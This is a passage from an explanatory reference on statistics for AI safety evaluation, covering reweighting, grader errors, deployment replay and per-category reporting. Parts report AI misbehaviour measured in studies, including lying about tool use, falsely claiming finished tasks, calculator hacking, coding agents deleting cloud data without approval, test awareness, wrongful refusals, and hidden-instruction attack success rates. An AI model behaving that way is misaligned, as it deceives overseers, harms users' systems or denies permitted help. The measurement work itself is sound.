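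The overall refusal rate depends on every category's share of traffic, and the shares must add up to 100%. To find the maximum, the tester gives every category its lowest plausible share, then assigns the remaining traffic to the category with the highest refusal rate until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next highest, and so on. Reversing the order gives the minimum. If A could be 93% to 97% of traffic and B 3% to 6.5%, the overall refusal rate could be from 0.74% to 1.47%.

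These ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals, so the tester should publish them and say where they come from. Any ranking can look uncertain if the ranges are wide enough, and ranges that are too narrow can hide real uncertainty.

### When one source carries most of the weight

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias, shows how to check whether a result depends on a single large weight. It tested how often 24 models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. Some of its analyses weighted each model by its share of a month's requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A result weighted by category of request can depend on a single large weight in the same way.

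One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had 40% of the weight. Martorell and colleagues calculated the effective number of models as 1/Σw², where w is each model's share, and got only 5.3. They therefore repeated every usage-weighted analysis without Luna, which raised the effective number to 12.4.

Leaving Luna out barely changed some findings. With Luna included, the odds of refusing a power-related request were 1.51 times as high when the user was an AI agent as when the user was human. Without Luna, they were 1.44 times as high. Results for single languages changed much more. For requests to reduce someone else's power, the odds of refusal in Hindi were 1.65 times those in English with Luna and 1.05 times without it. Martorell and colleagues kept Luna in their main results because the traffic was in fact that concentrated, though they caution that OpenRouter's users are mostly developers. Comparing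 the results with and without Luna shows which conclusions depend on it but doesn't establish which weights are right.

A tester can adapt this check by leaving out one source of traffic data, or the heaviest users, and recalculating the shares. If three of the five category D requests in the labelled sample came from one person, leaving that person out would reduce the estimated rate of harmful compliance from 26 to about 18.5 per 100,000. Leaving out category A wouldn't work, because the estimate would no longer describe all traffic.

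### False positives on rare outcomes

The calculations so far assume that the grader labels every response correctly. A grader's errors distort rates in the same way as a labeller's errors distort traffic shares. With s again standing for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate,

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If the grader's false positive rate f is 0.1% over all traffic, it adds about 100 false cases per 100,000 requests to the 26 real ones. If it also catches every real case, the measured rate is about 126 per 100,000, almost five times the true rate.

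In a reweighted test, a single grading mistake can distort the estimate more than that. If the tester checks responses in all four categories for harmful content and f is 0.1%, there is a 39% chance of at least one false positive among the 500 prompts in A, and each one adds 190 per 100,000 to the estimate. The invented example avoids this by defining harmful compliance as zero in A and B, which leaves only about 0.5 false cases per 100,000, from C and D. But this definition also excludes dangerous answers to harmless requests, and it relies on the category labels being right.

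Rates in real traffic are often low enough for this to matter. Williams and colleagues tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4's production traffic, and ten of them had measured rates below 100 per 100,000 turns. The lowest was self-harm, at 3.7. A grader with a false positive rate (f) of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 100 per 100,000 turns, so OpenAI's graders must make far fewer false positives on this traffic. But most of the turns flagged for self-harm could be false positives, and a small validation set would not reveal this. By the rule of three, a grader would have to label about 81,000 acceptable responses without a false positive to show that f is below 3.7 per 100,000.

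Graders are usually checked on far fewer responses. The automatic judge in *PowerBench* agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 transcripts. That is useful evidence in a study where models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. But even if a grader made no mistakes on 60 acceptable responses, its false positive rate could still be as high as 5%.

### Checking what the grader flags

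It is usually cheaper to check the responses that the grader flagged. The proportion of flagged cases that are real is the grader's precision, and

true rate = measured rate × precision / sensitivity.

Suppose a grader with perfect sensitivity labels a large sample of traffic and flags 126 responses per 100,000. People check 200 of the flagged responses and find that 41 were flagged correctly, a precision of 20.5%. The estimated true rate of unacceptable responses is then 26 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3.6 per 100,000 from the human check. People would have to check about 770,000 acceptable responses to get the same standard error by estimating the false positive rate f directly.

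Precision can vary widely between categories. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word patterns to flag abusive or manipulative messages from users, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge a sample of them. Precision was 82.4% for jailbreak attempts and 1.3% for hate. The sample had at most 80 messages from most categories, so its pooled precision of 37.6% did not represent all flagged messages. Weighting each category's precision by its number of flags gave 39.5%. That figure is reasonable for the total, but using it for hate alone would overstate the number of real cases about 30 times. The audit also had errors, because the judge saw only the first 600 characters of each message, and in 13.2% of messages the words that triggered the flag came after that point.

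When their estimates rise suddenly, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest check the rise before trusting it. They have the language model label the same sample again and send the most influential flagged items to experts. Safety testers could likewise start by checking the flagged responses with the largest weights. Dobi and colleagues also report that their false positives are usually borderline content rather than plainly harmless content. In a safety test, this would mean a higher false positive rate in B than in A, so a rate measured on ordinary requests would be too low for B.

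### Missed cases and correction

Missed cases have a more limited effect than false positives on rare outcomes. A grader that catches 90% of harmful responses loses a tenth of them, however rare they are. Dobi and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is

f / (1 − s + f).

If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones, its errors cancel out when about 1% of answers are harmful. It overstates rates below that and understates rates above it. In the invented example, applying this grader to all traffic would give about 123 harmful answers per 100,000 requests instead of the true 26, while applying it only to harmful requests would give a rate of 4.8% instead of 5.2%.

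A grader with very low sensitivity can hide a serious problem even when the outcome is common. The judge in *Catching One in Five* caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found in a company's AI agents. If a judge like that reported faults in 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, described earlier for traffic shares, also works for graded responses. The tester should apply it within each category before weighting, unless the grader's error rates are the same in all categories. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, reports corrected rates for open-ended answers, with intervals that include uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Someone simulating a reweighted rate can include this uncertainty by drawing new values of s and f in each repetition.

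If the purpose is to check whether a model stays below a limit, the tester can adjust the limit instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into one on the measured rate:

measured limit = f + (s − f) × true limit.

Suppose the limit is 50 harmful answers per 100,000 requests and the grader again has an s of 90% and an f of 0.1%. The limit then corresponds to a measured rate of 145 per 100,000, and the invented model passes with a measured rate of 123. If f were 0.13% instead, the same model with the same behaviour would have a measured rate of 153 and would fail. A limit this low is useful only if the tester knows f very precisely.

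### Grading errors that affect one model more than another

Comparing two models with the same grader does not guarantee that the grader's errors cancel. On OpenAI's challenging prompts about hate, 94.3% of GPT-5.4's responses were graded acceptable, compared with 86.8% of GPT-5.5's, so the apparent failure rate more than doubled. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translation.

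Reweighting would have carried the mistake into the estimate. If such prompts made up 0.1% of traffic (an invented figure), the reweighted rate would have risen from 5.7 to 13.2 per 100,000. A separate category for translation requests would have made the mistake easier to find, because all the extra failures would have appeared there.

OpenAI suspected a similar problem in its estimates of how often the models present made-up facts as true. The rate appeared higher for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI believed that removing identifying details from conversations might be causing false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models.

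Changes to the grader can also look like changes in the model. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's results on the challenging prompts because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the original system card. A tester who saves each model's responses can likewise regrade old responses with the new grader.

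## How reweighted and replayed estimates compare with rates in deployment

A developer with access to its own logs can estimate deployment rates without weights. It samples real conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. Each category of request appears in the sample about as often as in traffic, so the unweighted failure rate estimates the rate in deployment. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation, referred to here as replay.

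Replay suits common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose a developer replays 10,000 requests from the invented traffic. The estimate of wrongful refusals has a standard error of 74 per 100,000, compared with 198 from the 2,000-prompt test, because about 9,500 of the replayed requests come from category A. The estimate of harmful compliance has a standard error of 16 per 100,000, compared with 3.3 from the test, because the sample contains only about 50 harmful requests and two or three harmful answers. Matching the test's precision for harmful compliance would take the 236,000 requests calculated earlier.

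Replay assumes that future conversations will resemble the logged ones and that the model answers under the same conditions as in the product. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so replay misses any change in what users say when they talk to the new one.

### OpenAI's study of four releases

Williams and colleagues tested replay on ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main study excluded business accounts, temporary chats and the coding product Codex.

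The study used each model's conversations to forecast the next model's failure rates, which gave three rounds of forecasts. GPT-5 graded the final reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. None of the 20 is wrongful refusal, so the study cannot show how well replay forecasts it.

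The same graders labelled both the replayed and the production replies. A forecast therefore counts as accurate if it matches the graders' labels in production, even if those labels are wrong.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and, after the release, registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

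Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One predicts that the production rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other estimates production rates from results on OpenAI's challenging prompts.

### From test scores to production rates

The conversion assumes a straight line between the logarithms of the two rates:

log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β.

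Williams and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each of nine categories of harmful content, using the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then used the fitted values to calculate a forecast from GPT-5.4's test failure rate. They first applied Jeffreys smoothing to every rate because zero has no logarithm.

Reweighting is a special case of this line. If a category makes up a share w of traffic and the same-rate assumption holds, the production rate is w times the test failure rate, so α is 1 and β is log w. If the test prompts are harder than real requests by a constant factor, α is still 1 and only β changes. The slope α therefore measures whether failure rates on the test and in production are proportional.

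Refitting the line to the published rates gives slopes between −0.96 and 0.80 for the eight categories in which earlier models had any test failures. The slope is lowest for sexual content, where GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on the test but worse in production. The fitted line therefore predicts better behaviour in production from a worse test score. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative.

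Three points are far too few to establish a slope, and changes in traffic could have produced some of these results. Still, reweighting with fixed shares assumes a slope of 1, which these figures do not support.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories with challenging prompts, production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 comparisons. Williams and colleagues found that replay got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the results could not indicate a change. Across all 27 comparisons, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

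The sizes of the rates are harder to judge. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. With a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that error would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some failures are over 100 times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so using the previous model's rates as predictions would also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 both for replay and for assuming that rates don't change.

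The registered comparison used a score called the negative log-likelihood. If a forecast is p and the graders find K failures in N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. Common failures influence the average most. Replay scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the claim that replay is better overall.

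Two categories had large and nearly opposite effects on that average. Replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its use of tools in 198 of every 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. For made-up facts, replay forecast a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This split groups categories by how much they turned out to change, so a no-change forecast has to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and close to right in the second. A developer cannot know before release which categories will be in which group. The result still matters if the developer mainly wants warning of large changes and can tolerate extra error elsewhere.

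Replay scored better than the log-log fit in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they found and corrected a mistake in the fit after seeing the outcomes. The correction helped the fit, which had scored worse than replay in eight of nine categories under the forecasts frozen in April.

Three categories accounted for about 97% of replay's net advantage: sexual content, which had a negative slope, and non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, where GPT-5.4 had no test failures. For non-violent wrongdoing, the fit forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns and replay forecast 12.0, while the true rate was 11.4.

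Replay's worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

Replayed estimates were also too low in eight of the 11 categories of harmful content and sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had instead predicted that production rates would be below its forecasts, because the forecasts left out filters and other safeguards. Its forecast for harassment was 46.6 per 100,000. The revised forecast in April was 36.5, and the production rate was 63.4.

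### Separating replay error from changes in traffic

To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. That divides each forecast's error into two ratios:

forecast / production rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / production rate).

All the rates are for GPT-5.4, and both rates in the first ratio come from replay. The first ratio measures the effect of the change in traffic between the two models, and the second measures the effect of differences between replay and the live product. As with reweighting, the two errors can partly cancel.

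The largest errors came mostly from the second ratio. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. Changes in traffic alone never produced an error above about 2.5.

This suggests that the previous model's request mix is a usable guide to the next one's, which is mildly good news for reweighting. But these releases were only months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a big change in a model's capabilities.

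Traffic also changes between releases. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates for the same model and found that the median variation within a release was larger than the median change from one release to the next, although the largest changes tended to come with new releases. Some of the weekly variation may reflect changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) rather than changes in what users asked.

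The study drew conversations from a long stretch of past traffic, and its results suggest that using only the most recent traffic may have been better. The same probably applies to estimating the request mix. Shares from six months of logs have less sampling error than shares from two weeks, but they may not reflect how people use the product now.

The production rate also changes over time. For GPT-5.4, it came from two weeks of traffic, starting a week after release. A different two weeks would have given somewhat different rates, making some forecasts look better and others worse.

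### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI has since changed how it uses replay. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares a replay by the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a replay by GPT-5.5, so any bias that affects both models equally cancels out. The only statistically significant changes were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses on mental health. The threshold was a p-value of 0.1, with no correction for testing several categories, so ten categories with no real change would produce one false alarm on average.

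When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the estimated rates differed from production rates by a median factor of 1.2. This comparison tests the replay conditions but not the effect of changes in traffic. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay process too much.

Those changes in measurement probably explain most of the apparent drop in harassment from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet found no significant difference in harassment between the two models.

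Coding agents are harder to replay because they read files, run commands and change things outside the conversation. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, it could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

As a test of realism, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little to work from. It did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

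In September, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's rate is about 31% to 70% of Sol's.

These replays were less convincing. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so suspicion the models voiced does not explain the difference. The problem is much smaller in ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as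 for real ones.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers who lack access to a company's private logs can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat and compared the resulting rates with those in production. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

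Individual forecasts can be much less accurate. In their companion study of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use, such as misreporting what a tool returned. WildChat's short conversations from 2023 and 2024 contain little tool use.

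A model's private reasoning helps a grader judge whether the model was being dishonest, but outsiders usually can't see it either. When Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat grading without that reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. With so few categories, the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because it consists of conversations with OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 of its prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, but had no production rates from the other companies to check the results against.

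Both studies replayed random samples of WildChat without reweighting them. An outsider could try weighting the conversations to match the topic shares OpenAI publishes, which would combine replay with post-stratification. This would not help with tool use, because WildChat lacks conversations that involve it.

### A rough check on reweighting

Williams and colleagues did not test reweighting itself, but published figures allow a rough check. The calculation is this reference's own and does not come from any of the studies. It multiplies GPT-5.4's failure rate on OpenAI's challenging prompts by the share of WildChat messages that Zhao and colleagues found in the matching category. For sexual content, OpenAI reports a failure rate of 6.7%, and the WildChat share is 5.93%, so the estimate is

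6.7% × 5.93% = 0.397%, or 397 per 100,000.

The table compares these estimates with the other methods and with production.

| Category (rates per 100,000 turns) | Test rate × WildChat share (rough check) | Log-log fit | Replay | No change since GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 397 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 147 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
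| Violence | 134 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 8.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.65 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The reweighted estimates are wrong by factors of 2.3 to 9.7, too high in three categories and too low in two. Every other forecast in the table is within a factor of 2.2.

The log-log fit uses the same test scores, so its better results come from OpenAI's past production rates. Its slope is between 0.14 and 0.43 for every category in the table except sexual content, so even a large change in the test score changes the forecast only a little, and the forecast mostly reflects past production rates.

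The comparison is loose because WildChat's messages are about two years older than GPT-5.4's traffic and, as discussed earlier, may include an unusual amount of toxic content. The categories also differ. WildChat's violence label can apply to any message with violent content, while OpenAI's violence category covers only disallowed depictions of graphic violence or injury. Many of the labelled messages are therefore very unlikely to lead to a failure in OpenAI's category.

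The units also differ, since the WildChat shares count users' messages and the production rates count the assistant's replies. A request for jokes about some nationality may contain nothing hateful and still get a hateful answer. The WildChat share would miss that request, which may partly explain why the estimate for hate is too low.

Each estimate multiplies a category's share of traffic by its failure rate on the test, so comparing the estimate with the rate in deployment cannot show which factor is wrong. For the test's failure rates to hold in production, sexual content would have to make up 1.6% of traffic instead of 5.9%, and self-harm 0.28% instead of 0.05%.

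The self-harm figure is odd. OpenAI's own 2025 estimate of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent was also 0.05%. If all the production failures came from those messages, the model would be failing on 7.4% of them, nearly six times its failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty. It seems more likely that many of the failures occurred in other conversations, or that the grader flagged acceptable replies.

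The check suggests that hard test prompts aren't the only problem with the same-rate assumption, since they would make every estimate too high, and the one for self-harm was too low. A tester therefore couldn't correct the estimates by dividing them all by one constant. To match the rates in deployment, the estimate for violence would have to be divided by about ten and the one for self-harm multiplied by about six. No constant would work for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4's test failure rate was zero.

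A developer could do much better than the rough check by labeling recent traffic and test prompts with the same classifier and choosing prompts at random within each category. The rough check combines the public numbers without either step.

A model can also look worse in tests without looking worse in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated models released in August, reports a test in which simulated users discuss self-harm over many turns. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 9.9%, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in online experiments and said it would investigate the disparity. If the live rate was near GPT-5.4's 3.7 per 100,000, an online experiment would need about 200,000 replies from each model to have a good chance of detecting a tripling of that rate.

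### Rare failures bring the weights back

Replay cannot measure failures that hardly ever appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a one in ten chance of including it.

Old conversations also provide little information about new uses. When a developer gives a model new tools or launches it in a new product, the existing logs contain no examples of people using them. Users may also give a more capable model harder or riskier tasks than before.

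For rare failures, Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the resulting bias. They also cite the importance sampling over responses described earlier, which is used to find rare answers to a given prompt rather than the prompts that lead to them.

In the invented traffic, the classifier described earlier flags 14,450 of every million requests, including 90% of the harmful ones. Suppose the developer replays 3,000 flagged requests and 7,000 others. Each flagged request then represents about 4.8 requests in the logs, and each of the others about 141. If harmful answers are as common among the harmful requests the classifier misses as among those it catches, this sampling reduces the standard error for harmful compliance from 16 to 6.9 per 100,000.

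As in the earlier example, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the requests that looked safe, where a single harmful answer would add 14 per 100,000 to the estimate. The new model may also fail on requests that the classifier misses because it was built from past failures.

Replay with oversampling is a reweighted safety test with two categories, flagged and unflagged requests. Unlike in an ordinary test, the prompts in each category are drawn at random from real requests. The same-rate assumption therefore depends only on whether the logged traffic is still current and the replay conditions match the live product.

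## Reporting rates by category instead of one pooled figure

A weighted failure rate applies to one mix of requests at one time. If developers also publish the rate for each category, readers can recalculate the figure for a different mix or when better traffic data arrive. But a table with many rows is harder to use for comparing models or deciding on a release, and easier to quote selectively.

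### What readers can do with category rates

Results by language are a simple example. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners for cyberdefence, Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, refused 0.71% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The rate was 0.39% in English and 1.11% in Hindi. A company whose users all write in English should therefore expect about 0.39% on such requests. One that gets 80% of them in Hindi and 20% in English should expect

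0.8 × 1.11% + 0.2 × 0.39% = 0.97%.

Neither company could have worked this out from the overall 0.71%.

Rates by type of request work the same way. Suppose an IT help desk adopts the invented model, and a fifth of its harmless requests look risky. Its wrongful refusal rate would be 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 8% = 1.76%, about three times the rate in the developer's traffic. Finer categories would give a more accurate estimate, because the help desk's risky-looking requests would mostly be about computer processes. If the model refuses 2% of those and 32% of questions about medicine, as in the earlier version of the example, the help desk's rate is only 0.56%.

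Readers can also correct the traffic shares later without rerunning the test. If a larger sample showed that category D made up 0.1% of requests instead of 0.05%, its contribution would double from 12.5 to 25 per 100,000 requests, and total harmful compliance would rise from 26 to 38.5.

Separate rates also keep a bad category visible. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests in Anthropic's main single-turn test, but it failed on more than 25% of those about illegal and controlled substances. Anthropic disclosed the higher failure rate in the text below the table.

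Anthropic's online Transparency Hub (2026) gives another example, from a test of attacks that hide instructions in emails or web pages. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time overall against Claude Haiku 5.5. The rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. For someone planning to use the model that way, 24.4% is the relevant rate. The plain average of the three rates is 9.5%, so the overall figure presumably weights them unequally.

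### The weights in Anthropic's overall rate

Anthropic's cards from July and September 2026 define the harmless response rate as the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. This rate is pooled, so each policy area counts in proportion to its share of the test prompts. The sections on single-turn tests don't give the number of prompts in each policy area, but readers can infer something about the weights from the published results.

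Mythos Preview's overall rate is 97.84%, which is also the plain average of its rates in seven languages and of its rates with and without extended reasoning. Each language therefore appears to count for a seventh of the total, however many people use it.

The weight of the illegal substances category is harder to determine. Mythos Preview's overall rate was 1.43 points below Opus 4.6's, and Anthropic attributes the gap almost entirely to this category. Opus 4.6 failed there less than 5% of the time, so the two models' failure rates in the category differ by more than 20 points. That makes the category's weight at most about 1.43/20, or 7%. Anthropic's later cards count 16 policy areas, which would each get 6.25% under equal weighting, so the results are consistent with equal weights but don't prove them.

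Real requests are very unlikely to divide equally between 16 areas. If the areas had equal weights and Mythos Preview failed on exactly 25% of prompts about illegal substances, it would fail on about 0.64% of prompts in the other areas. Its overall failure rate would then be 0.9% if illegal substances made up 1% of real harmful requests, and 5.5% if they made up 20%.

The choice of categories also made a harder test look easier. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on a set of harmful requests that Anthropic had rewritten to hide their intent, compared with 97.84% on the ordinary set. Anthropic explains that the harder set had no prompts about illegal substances. It was also only in English.

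Changes to the test also affect comparisons over time. Opus 4.6's harmless response rate was 99.64% in its own system card but 99.27% in the Mythos Preview card, so the same model's failure rate had doubled. Between the two cards, Anthropic had added tests on illegal substances and reorganised its tests on self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. Published rates for each area would have let readers compare the two models on the areas that stayed the same.

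Anthropic publishes separate rates for some areas. Claude Opus 5, tested without a system prompt, scored 100% for child safety, 99.28% for suicide and self-harm, and 96.89% for disordered eating. All three are above its overall rate of 96.34%, so the remaining areas must average less than that. Anthropic names illegal substances as one of the two main reasons Opus 5 scored below recent models, but gives no separate rate for that area. Anthropic probably chose the areas for separate tables because of public concern, not because the scores were good. Even so, a reader who saw only those tables would overestimate the model's overall performance.

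Results also depend on the product. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% without a system prompt on the API, the interface developers use to build their own products. On claude.ai, with Anthropic's system prompt, the rate was 99.53%. The model ranked last of the five Anthropic compared on the API, but was only 0.01 points behind the best of the four compared on claude.ai. A model's developer should therefore report category rates for each product, or say which product the rates describe.

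For conversations with several turns, Anthropic reports each risk area separately and warns against comparing scores between areas, because each has its own grading rubric. The warning also applies to weighted averages, which make sense only if "failure" means roughly the same thing in every category.

### OpenAI's two kinds of figure

OpenAI separates difficulty from frequency. Its GPT-5.5 card has a table of results for nine categories of challenging prompts, with no overall average. It also estimates how often each kind of violation would occur in representative traffic, such as the 0.056% of turns for harassment before other safeguards. (Such forecasts for earlier models were often off by a factor of 1.5 or more.)

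The unweighted average of the acceptable-response rates in the nine-category table fell from 93.6% for GPT-5.4 to 91.8% for GPT-5.5. Reporting only that average would have hidden three different changes. The rate for extremism fell from 100% to 92.5%, which may be a real regression. The rate for hate also fell by 7.5 points, but OpenAI identified a grading error on translation requests as the cause. The rate for harassment rose by 3.2 points.

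OpenAI says that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant, but the table has no sample sizes or intervals, so readers cannot check this or tell which regressions are significant. The table also gives no matching traffic shares for the challenging prompts. The prevalence estimates are more useful for predicting the model's behavior in everyday use of ChatGPT, but a company with different traffic cannot use them to separate how common a topic is from how often the model fails on it.

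### The case for a single figure

Someone choosing between two models has to combine the categories. With 16 rows for each model and no stated weights, many readers will give every row equal importance or remember only the worst one. A single figure combines the rows by the same rule for both models. This is a good reason to publish a weighted total, which can appear beside the table. The developer should set the weights before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose them to suit a model.

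Setting a single threshold for the average also makes release decisions simple, but it lets good results in some categories make up for bad results in another. Mythos Preview would have passed a requirement of 97% harmless responses despite its results on illegal substances. A developer can instead set one threshold for the weighted total and another that every category must meet.

The second condition is workable only if each category has enough prompts. If the upper limit on each category's failure rate must be below 10%, then by the rule of three, a category with no failures needs more than 30 prompts to pass. The average category at AIR-Bench's finest level has 18, so it could not pass even with no failures.

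Many rows also produce false alarms. If a new model is exactly as good as the old one in 16 categories, and the tester checks each for a difference at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of categories, giving about 0.3% for each. This makes real changes harder to detect, so each category would need about 84% more prompts to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a given change.

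In safety testing, missing a real regression can be worse than investigating a false one. A tester can therefore use the ordinary 5% threshold to decide which categories to retest on fresh prompts. With 16 unchanged categories, the first round produces 0.8 false alarms on average, and 0.04 remain after a second round at the same threshold. The developer should reserve claims of a significant change for results that pass the second round or the stricter threshold.

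A similar problem arises when a tester checks a category repeatedly and keeps adding prompts until its result looks acceptable. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good systems in which the tester looked at an ordinary 95% interval after every batch of results and stopped as soon as it favoured the first system. The tester wrongly concluded that the first system was better in 16.4% of runs, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single planned look.

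Hait also calculates how much wider the interval for the total becomes when it is built from category intervals that are all guaranteed at once. If a study has J equally weighted categories with similar variation, adding up their intervals gives a result at least √J times as wide as an interval calculated directly for the total. With 16 categories, it would be at least four times as wide, or about six times with ordinary normal intervals.

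The total's interval gets wider when a developer adds up the categories' worst cases, as in the earlier example of five topics. Publishing category intervals doesn't widen it, because a developer can calculate the total's interval directly, with the variance formula or simulation described earlier, and list the category intervals next to it. Hait recommends the direct method when only one fixed mix matters, and separate guarantees when readers need results for each category or may change the weights later, and a public system card has readers with both needs.

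Selective quotation is the hardest problem to prevent. A company can advertise its best category, and a critic can quote its worst. Developers also select results when they write summaries. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic summarises results on election requests and resistance to attacks for Haiku 5.5, but on political even-handedness and honesty for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and refers readers to the full cards for the rest. Publishing the same categories for every model, with a total weighted the same way, would make selective quotation easier to spot. A single figure with undisclosed weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the choice of test prompts can also favour a model.

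### When new weights leave the ranking unchanged

Changing the weights doesn't always change which model ranks first. Hait chose three weightings in advance for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects, and applied them to published results for 15 language models. One gave every subject equal weight, one weighted subjects by their number of questions, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects.

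All 15 models kept the same rank under the three weightings, although their scores changed. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with scores of 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, between 9.8 and 10.7 points ahead of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in second place.

No weighting could have put Mixtral ahead, because Llama had the better score in all 57 subjects, by margins from 0.3 to 31.6 points. (Chance errors in the category scores can make one model appear to lead everywhere when it doesn't.)

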